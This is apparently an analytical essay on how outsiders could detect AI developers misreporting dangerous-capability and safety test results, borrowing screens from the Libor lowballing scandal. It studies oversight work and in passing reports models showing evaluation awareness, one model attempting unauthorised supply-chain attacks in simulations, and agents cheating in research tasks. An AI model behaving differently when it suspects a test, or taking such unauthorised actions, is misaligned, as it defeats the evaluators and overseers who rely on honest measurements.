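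Barnett and Thiergart would go further and require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to explain, for example, why failing a test means a model could not do the real, more complicated task. Outside experts would review the answers, and development would stop if the experts found them inadequate. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, the rule might halt much work. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without that penalty, because outsiders would know which ones to test.

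The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more modest and easier to apply. Under it, developers should disclose details of their chemical and biological tests, including the model version, the elicitation, the number of runs and any human scores used for comparison. They should also explain what results would have changed their conclusion.

Anthropic's September card meets much of this for the RNA test. It gives the time and computing allowances, the number of attempts (eight per model), and the size of the human comparison group (57 people, told to spend no more than two to three hours). It gives two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. A competent outsider would know roughly how to repeat the test, but could not use the same sequences because they are unpublished.

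The card is much less complete about how the results led to the final decision. Anthropic lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but doesn't give a score or combination of results that would have put it over that threshold. Recording those criteria before testing would limit a developer's choices, much as recording a range before hearing from the traders would have limited a Libor submitter's.

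*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the scores.

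For AI research, Anthropic does give a number. It decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for two reasons, one of which was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR estimated two months later that the speed-up inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. Readers can't check Anthropic's conclusion against its own measurements, because the company removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report as too sensitive.

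## Checking developers' results against outside measurements

The screens that best caught lowballing in 2008 compared banks' quotes with something the submitters didn't control, such as the price of insuring against a bank's default. AI has no such market price, but outsiders can repeat a developer's test, give the model new questions of the same kind, or predict its score from its other results.

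Whether a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is suspicious depends on which is higher. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one, because better methods might still bring the ability out. If a developer reports that its model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, an outsider who gets 10 per cent has probably tried less hard. An outsider who gets 50 per cent has shown that the developer's figure was too low, whether through carelessness or by design. On tests that developers advertise, such as mathematics, a lower outside score is the suspicious result.

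### Running the same test again

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI mostly keeps private. On 18 April 2025, after o3's release, Epoch published a score of about 10 per cent (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. With the numbers of problems involved, the combined standard error is about 3.7 points, a quarter of the gap. But the two tests differed in other ways:

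| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version from before the release | Released version |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Set-up | OpenAI's own, perhaps with better tools and more computing time | Epoch's own |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the problems and the set-up as possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's 25 per cent and Epoch's lower score. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3 on its own puzzles, said that the released o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI had said in December that the 25 per cent came from heavy use of computing time, and had published a lower score close to the one Epoch later found.

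The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 kept those problems, those 45 answers alone would give o3 15.5 per cent. The rest must come from the model or the set-up, and Epoch's rerun can't separate their effects. The rerun did show that the model available to the public scored well below the advertised figure, though it didn't show that OpenAI's figure was false.

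A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32 per cent with a programming tool, while Epoch got 11 per cent with its own set-up. If these had been tests of a dangerous ability, neither gap would have suggested that OpenAI was hiding anything, because its own testers got higher scores from the models than the outside testers did.

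Most reruns agree with the developer more closely. Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most pairs of scores were close, and systematic overstatement was rare. One exception was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65 per cent. Epoch AI measured an average of 55 per cent over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points, and attributed the difference to test settings. Developers want high GPQA scores, though, so this record is weak evidence of how they report results they would prefer to be low.

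On longer tasks, a model's score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools and manages its memory. According to The Decoder, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a bug-fixing test by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Gaps can be far larger when the first test was weak. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test on a common type of memory flaw in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the examples. With a new scaffold from another team, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5 per cent figure came from Meta's published benchmark, so OpenAI had no part in it. If OpenAI had reported that figure itself, the later result would have looked like proof that it had deliberately understated the model's ability.

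Outside testers also make mistakes. Epoch AI found that faults in the services through which testers reach a model were the biggest source of errors. When it ran the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems on xAI's Grok 4, eight requests ended in network errors, and Epoch generally marked such failures as wrong answers. Grok 4's official score was 2 per cent, or one problem. If it had also solved the eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19 per cent. On a test of a dangerous ability, errors like these would lower the outside score and help hide a developer's understatement.

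### Two correct scores, 30 points apart

Even a single tester can get very different results for one model. In the test ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize runs each model in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features its developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model OpenAI released in September 2026:

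| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 100 per cent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both scores are correct, and the difference comes from the set-up. ARC Prize publishes both because the standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with its developer's own tools.

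OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives 99.9 per cent, the highest of the twelve scores in the table. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6 per cent, and OpenAI called such adjustments normal. The two figures match ARC Prize's results at high and maximum effort.

Reporting the best of several results makes a model look better on a reasoning test, but it is the right practice when testing for a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker would also look for the best set-up. A developer that wanted to look safe could instead report a lower result, the equivalent of the 62.7 or even the 17.5. It could describe its method accurately, and anyone who repeated the test the same way would confirm the number.

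An outsider who reruns a test with the developer's set-up can detect an invented score but not a half-hearted test. To detect a half-hearted test, the outsider has to try harder than the developer did, and that extra effort would be expected to raise the score even if the developer had tested in good faith. A much higher score would be hardest to explain innocently if the outsider used the same model and questions with simpler tools and a smaller budget.

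### Giving the model fresh questions

A rerun can also repeat an error if the model saw the questions during training. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about 1,200 new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match a widely used older set, GSM8k, in the number of steps needed and in difficulty for people. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost very little. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems' text tended to lose more, which suggests they had partly memorised the old problems.

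Comparing models guards against the most likely false alarm, a drop in scores caused by harder questions. If every model loses 5 points, the new questions are probably harder. If most lose 1 point and one loses 8, that model probably trained on the old questions or close copies of them. This need not be deliberate, since popular test questions circulate online and end up in training data by accident.

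Among safety results, this method best suits tests of safeguards and behaviour, because developers gain from high scores on them. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of 500 published harmful requests but only 90 per cent of 500 fresh ones that are just as hard to recognise. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the 9-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 50 requests in each set, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the same gap would be weak evidence.

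Training a model on the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge would normally raise its score and make it look more dangerous. A developer that wanted a low score might instead train the model to fail the known questions. The sign of this would be a higher score on the fresh set than on the known questions, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues were looking for.

Small gaps between a developer's results and outside measurements mean little, since changing a test can reverse the order of two unchanged models, as Anthropic's update of its virology questions did. New questions on pathogens are also hard to produce, because few people can write them or check that they are as difficult as the old ones. Publishing them would make it easier to train other models on them, so each set is useful only for a limited time.

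Some test makers therefore keep questions private from the start. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports leading scores only on sets it has not published. For the second version of its puzzles, the foundation checked that at least two ordinary people could solve each one, which helps keep the difficulty even. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so a set stays completely private only if it is never used to test such models.

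Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark shows that it matters who has access to the questions and solutions. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the material when it tested o3. Epoch admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been clearer about the commission. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had not trained on the material but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Epoch then planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions.

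In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems in the planned test. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did this. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch published its assessment about three months later, once the model was on sale.

### Predicting one score from the others

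The third method needs no access to the model. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so a single number for each model's general ability predicts many of its scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to put models on a common scale even if they had taken different tests. The formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

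C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer adjusts these values for every model and test until the expected scores match the reported ones as closely as possible.

A developer that understated one dangerous ability would then have one score that doesn't fit the rest. In this invented example, a is 0.1 for every test:

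| Test | Difficulty | Reported score | Ability the score implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 140 | 88% | 160 |
| Coding | 150 | 73% | 160 |
| Mathematics | 165 | 38% | 160 |
| Virology | 155 | 40% | 151 |

The first three scores put the model's ability at 160, and a model of that ability should score 62 per cent in virology. The reported score of 40 per cent is 22 points below that. If honest virology scores are normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 points, an honest developer would report a score this low only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

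Smaller understatements are harder to catch. A screen that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest scores would flag only shortfalls of at least 13 points. It would catch about 80 per cent of 20-point understatements, 35 per cent of 10-point ones and 15 per cent of 5-point ones.

In practice, honest scores can differ from the prediction by much more than 8 points. The security company Irregular tested two of OpenAI's models on several sets of hacking tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for its FrontierCyber challenges:

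| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |

If a is the same for all three groups, the jump from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges implies that Astra should have solved 65 per cent of the medium ones, but it solved only 30 per cent. A screen would have flagged this 35-point shortfall, which is larger than the one in the invented example. Yet Irregular ran all the tests itself and had no reason to hold the model back on the medium challenges. Giving each group its own value of a would improve the fit, but estimating those values reliably requires results from many more than two models.

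An unusually low biology score can also be accurate and desirable if the developer left dangerous material out of the training data to make the model worse at virology. The screen can't distinguish this case from a weak test, though the developer could explain what it removed and let an outsider check. Refusals cause the same problem if the tested version still has its safety training.

The method also fails if all developers understate the same ability by a similar amount. If every company's virology score is too low, the fitted difficulty of the test goes up and no model stands out, just as comparing banks with each other couldn't reveal lowballing by the whole Libor panel. Avoiding this would require estimating the difficulty from scores that outsiders measured.

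The tests that a prediction depends on are also becoming too easy for the models. On a test with a difficulty of 120, a model with an ability of 160 should score 98.2 per cent and one with an ability of 170 should score 99.3 per cent. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that small. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so that result is little help in predicting how much better the model might be at anything else.

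### The British test that agreed with OpenAI

An outside check can also support a developer's report. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

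On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of whether models can carry out such an attack. Instead of repeating OpenAI's tests, it had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier and easier network, this one had no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research, and had no human help:

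| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be due to luck, since a model with a success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12. The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

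The evidence supports the part of OpenAI's definition that concerns new kinds of attack, but it has limits. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several that the institute disclosed. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and one of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The network was therefore less hardened than the institute had intended. But better tools or a larger budget might have improved the models' results further.

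The agreement is only modest evidence of OpenAI's honesty, because a developer trying to look safe would have given a lower rating than Critical. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more relevant to that kind of misreporting. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at High, and Sol failed every attempt to break into Zero Energy, which fits that rating. But these failures are weaker evidence than a success would have been. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

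The institute hasn't yet published results on Zero Energy for any other company's models, though it plans to test some. Once it does, several developers' ratings can be checked against results on the same network. If a model that its developer rated well below Critical broke in as reliably as the Astra models did, the developer would need to justify that rating.

### Where outsiders have nothing to compare

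All three methods work best on a model that outsiders can use freely. Before a release, they depend on the developer's permission. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week before OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI then tightened the safeguards for the launch. If a company uses a model only internally and lets nobody else test it, there is no outside score, and a prediction from the model's other results would rest entirely on the company's own numbers.

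Safeguards can keep outsiders from checking a developer's results even after a model is released. In June 2026 several independent testers reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that the model refused some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming test, every task went to the weaker model. Anyone checking a low score from Anthropic might have found an equally low one and taken it as confirmation, when it measured the safeguards or the weaker model. The British institute avoided this because it could test OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do.

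Outsiders can test a model's behaviour in their own simulations, and their results don't always match the developer's. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI had flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its own simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse when a shortcut is available. The institute's finding is a good reason to doubt that Astra is better behaved in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misreported its results.

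Neither simulation measures how often a model misbehaves in real use, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a staged temptation can reveal bad behaviour but can't establish that a model is safe. Records of what the model did for its users come closest to providing a true value, and the developer keeps those records.

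## Looking for irregular patterns in developers' own numbers

Outsiders who can't test a model can still examine the figures its developer publishes. Economists had little more than the published quotes when they searched Libor for irregular digit patterns, unusual steadiness and bunching, and each of their tests can be adapted to AI results. Researchers have already used related methods to audit public rankings of AI models. In the examples below, safety scores not attributed to a named developer are invented to show what each test could catch.

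### Scores that the arithmetic rules out

The second-digit test transfers badly to AI safety results. Benford's law suits numbers that range over several powers of ten, and a percentage score cannot exceed 100. If a developer's safeguards always block between 95 and 99.9 per cent of attacks, every accurate score will start with a 9 and have a second digit of 5 or more. These honest results would fail the test as badly as the Fed's interest rate target did.

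Checking last digits works no better on a small test. On a 50-question test, each question is worth 2 percentage points, so every score is an even number. A chi-square screen for equally common final digits would then give a statistic at least as large as the number of scores, so 22 honest scores would be enough to fail it at the 1 per cent level.

But those 2-point steps make a simpler check possible. On a 50-question test, 43 correct answers give a score of 86 per cent and 44 give 88, so no single run can give 87.3 per cent. An average of three runs can, because 131 correct answers out of 150 is 87.3 per cent, but an average of two, four or five runs can't. Dropping a few faulty questions wouldn't explain the figure either, because a single run needs at least 55 questions to produce it.

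The check loses its force as the test gets longer:

| Answers behind the score | Possible scores, to one decimal place | Chance that a made-up score passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 5% |
| 150 | 151 | 15% |
| 200 | 201 | 20% |
| 500 | 501 | 50% |
| 1,000 or more | all 1,001 | 100% |

An extra decimal place makes this check even more precise. OpenAI reported that 99.79 per cent of its automated prompt-injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra failed. If that is a simple share of all attacks, there must have been at least 466 of them. With fewer, one successful attack would lower the figure to 99.78 or less, and no successful attacks would leave it at 100. A reader who knew that a developer had run only 300 attacks could tell that a score of 99.79 needed explaining.

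The explanation might be harmless. Graders may give half marks, the developer may average several smaller tests of different lengths, or someone may have mistyped a digit. To use the check, a reader needs to know the number of questions, the number of runs and the marking scheme.

The check also catches only invented or garbled figures. A developer that allows its model one attempt at each exercise instead of ten gets a real score, which will pass. The check is more useful for spotting runs that a developer didn't mention. If a company presents 87.3 per cent as the result of one run of 50 questions, which is impossible, it may have averaged three runs, and a reader could reasonably ask whether there were others.

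### Scores that are too steady

The Libor variance screens had no reliable figure for how much honest quotes should differ. For test scores, there is a formula. If a model has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent, then:

standard deviation of the score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that gets 90 per cent right on 100 questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. Across five tests, each with 100 new questions, the highest and lowest scores should be about 7 points apart on average.

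Suppose a developer reports 90, 90, 90, 91 and 90. The chance that at least four of five honest scores are identical and the fifth is no more than a point away is about 0.0015, or 1 in 670. That would justify asking for the raw results but not much more, especially if someone found the scores by searching through many system cards. A reader who checked 500 honest sets of five would have about an even chance of finding one this steady.

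The calculation falls apart if the developer used the same questions each time, because some questions are easy for the model and others are beyond it. Only those it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong make the score vary:

| Source of the five scores | Standard deviation | Chance of scores this close |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions each time | 3.0 points | 0.15% |
| Same questions: 80 always right, 20 right half the time | 2.2 points | 0.4% |
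| Same questions: 88 always right, 8 always wrong, 4 right half the time | 1.0 point | 8% |
| Same questions, with the same answers every time | 0 | 100% |

The average score is 90 per cent in every row. A reader who sees only the five totals can't tell the first row from the last, so the screen needs results for each question, or at least a statement of whether the questions changed. Reusing questions is a sensible way to compare successive models, so many honest series will look steady.

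The screen is also weak near 100 per cent, where many safeguard results now fall. If the true score is 99 per cent instead of 90, five fresh tests of 100 questions will come out this close together about 10 per cent of the time.

Related questions have the opposite effect. Suppose the 100 questions are 20 problems in five versions each, and the model gets either all five versions of a problem right or all five wrong. The standard deviation then rises from 3 points to 6.7, so five nearly equal scores are even less likely. A reader who treated the questions as independent would underestimate how odd the scores were.

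Reported scores can be misleadingly steady even if each one comes from a real run. A tester who expects 90 per cent may rerun a test whenever the score looks wrong and keep the first result that looks right. The reader then couldn't tell how much the model's performance varied.

Someone with access to the testers' records could find those missing runs. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an automated inspector with that kind of access, which checks research done by AI agents. It reads an agent's logs and file changes for signs of cheating, including "suspiciously perfect metric patterns". The researchers refined it by planting known kinds of cheating for it to find. Although it checks AI agents' work rather than developers' safety reports, the same approach would suit an auditor who could see a company's test logs.

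### Results just under a threshold

Youle looked for Libor quotes that clustered at the edge of the range that counted. A developer that wants to avoid extra safety requirements would have a similar reason to keep its results just under a threshold. Suppose 12 of its results are within 2 points of a threshold, and 10 of them are below it. If honest results were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, 10 or more would be below the threshold only about 2 per cent of the time.

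Neither assumption is safe. When most models score well below a threshold, results usually become rarer as the score rises, so there will be more just under the threshold than just over it. The results may also come in pairs, for example if the developer tests each model with two similar sets of questions. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Honest results near the threshold | Chance that 10 or more of 12 are below it |
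|---|---|
| Independent, 50 per cent below | 2% |
| Independent, 60 per cent below | 8% |
| Independent, 70 per cent below | 25% |
| Six pairs, each with both results on the same side, 50 per cent below | 11% |

Honest engineering can also make safeguard results cluster just above the required score. A developer that requires its model to refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests may train it until it refuses 99.2 per cent and then stop. The screen therefore makes more sense for tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer should be trying to find the model's limit rather than reach a particular score.

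Even there the screen has little power. Suppose a developer reports 12 independent results, each equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold if the developer is honest. To wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of honest developers, the screen can flag only those with at least 10 results below the threshold. Now suppose a developer shades its results, so that three of every five that should have been above the threshold fall below it. On average 80 per cent of its results will then be below, and the screen will flag it about 56 per cent of the time. With only four results the screen can never flag anyone, because an honest developer will have all four below the threshold 6 per cent of the time, which is already over the 5 per cent limit.

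Few developers could supply 12 suitable results. The scores have to be close to a fixed numerical threshold, and many important thresholds aren't fixed numbers. Only one of Anthropic's two virology scores for Mythos 5.1 was within 0.02 of the level that the company considers notable.

The shortage gets worse as a developer's models improve. Their scores on a given test start well below the threshold, may come close to it for a release or two, and then move well past it. Each test might therefore provide only one or two useful results, whereas banks submitting Libor quotes had a new cutoff to aim at every day.

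Combining several developers' results would provide more cases, but the developers use different tests and thresholds. An irregular pattern in the combined data also would not show who had shaded a score, because it would look much the same whether one company had shaded ten results or ten companies had shaded one each.

### Picking the best of several versions

A developer usually trains several versions of a model before choosing one to release. If it chooses the version with the highest test score, that score will probably be too high, even if the developer ran every test properly. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest-scoring version was probably luckier than most.

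Suppose ten versions each have a true score of 70 per cent. On a test of 200 questions, the standard deviation of one version's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, so a developer that reports the highest can expect it to be about 75 per cent. On a test of a dangerous ability, a developer that wanted to look safe could instead report the lowest score, which would be about 65 per cent.

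Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the expected gain is:

gain = c × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here c is 0.85 for three versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. For the 200-question test, the gains in percentage points are:

| Versions tested | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.46 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
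| 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The correlations of 0.46 and 0.90 come from a single family of models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how closely five variants of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, resembled one another. They found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions and 0.46 when they used the average score on two tests.

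The difference arose because one test was much larger. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had 14,042 questions, while the school mathematics set GSM8k had 1,319. Most of the pooled questions therefore came from MMLU, and the variants' results on it were very similar. But the average score weighted the tests equally, and GSM8k was much noisier, accounting for about 91 per cent of the chance variation in the average. The variants' results on it were also far less similar. Using the pooled correlation would therefore have greatly understated the effect of selection.

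Even that result depended on what Yang and Chen treated as random. When they treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation between average scores rose to 0.92. So the right correction depends on details that readers can't get from a published score.

Selection of this kind has happened on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. Yang and Chen note that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release.

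*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulations in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A model 100 points ahead of another on the Arena's scale should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The researchers also entered multiple variants in the real Arena and found that this could improve a company's ranking even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

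An outsider who doesn't know how many versions a company tested can't calculate the correction. Yang and Chen instead asked how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. A lead normally has to be at least 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. In their illustrations, the best of 27 related versions needs a lead of 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, the same as the best of 5 to 19 independent versions.

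They applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different public ranking. In 391 cases, the lead wasn't statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the remaining three would no longer be convincing if there had been three or more hidden versions. On a later edition of the ranking, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing after every adjustment they showed. Ordinary noise was a bigger problem for most of these rankings than hidden selection.

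The same method could test a safety claim. Suppose a developer reports that its model resisted 97 per cent of 500 attacks and a rival's resisted 94 per cent of another 500. The 3-point lead is 2.3 times its standard error of 1.3 points, which is convincing if the developer tested only one version. If the leads of different versions were independent, it would still be convincing with up to four versions. In practice the leads would be correlated, so it could still be convincing with a few more.

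This shows only how much undisclosed testing the claim could withstand, not whether the developer tested five versions or fifty. The developer could disclose how many it tested. It could also retest its chosen version on fresh questions. In the example with ten equal versions, the winner's expected score would fall from 75 to 70.

Choosing the best version isn't dishonest in itself, and customers presumably want the best one. It becomes a problem when a developer presents the selected score as if it had tested only one version, or doesn't report the versions that looked more dangerous.

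### When a series suddenly changes direction

A screen can also look for a break in a series, such as a score that rises steadily for years and then stops. A series that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows the appeal of this test and its main weakness.

Pachocki (2026) published measurements of pretraining loss for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text kept out of training, so a lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is (0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11) ÷ 3, or 0.34.

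Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure in shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as "common limits". A company would promise not to cross each limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. A developer close to a limit would gain by reporting a higher loss than the true one, so it matters whether outsiders could detect the false report.

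In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The lines meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year at the earlier rate and by about 17 per cent a year at the later one.

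Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A wide range is unsurprising with so few models and only months of data after the break. Choosing the split date that shows the largest change will also exaggerate the change, unless the test accounts for all the dates tried.

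*Progress or a change in measurement.* A real break in a developer's numbers can have several causes. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested one that involves no misreporting. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in early 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. The company could then catch up quickly by combining that research with computing power it had not yet used. The writer doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits the timing well.

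Another possibility is that the measurement changed. OpenAI switched tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the published series may not correct for this. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 100. The average loss is 0.40 if the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, but 0.50 if the new one cuts it into 200 longer tokens, even though the model predicts the passage just as well.

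GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch can't explain a drop in 2026. But it could have hidden some of the earlier progress, which would make the first line too flat and the break too sharp. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI says the sample of code is small.

Misreporting is also possible, but the break doesn't suggest it. A company trying to avoid a future limit would want its loss to look high, but OpenAI reported a sharp fall. It might have wanted to impress investors, but reporting the fall also revealed its progress to competitors. Outsiders can't check by repeating the measurement, because the sample comes from OpenAI's private code.

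The next step is to check whether other measures changed at the same time. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in two indexes of model capabilities, its own and Epoch AI's. That might look like evidence against OpenAI's figures, much as a gap between Libor and another market rate looked like evidence against the banks.

But pretraining loss and ability can diverge even when developers report both honestly. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. In a note that Techkoll summarises, METR researchers also hypothesise that models differ in how well they use long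 answers, and using them better could raise benchmark scores without changing the loss much.

Another developer's series is a better but still imperfect comparison. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had fallen more steadily before. This is some evidence that something real changed across the industry. The two companies used different text, so nobody can compare the sizes of the changes directly.

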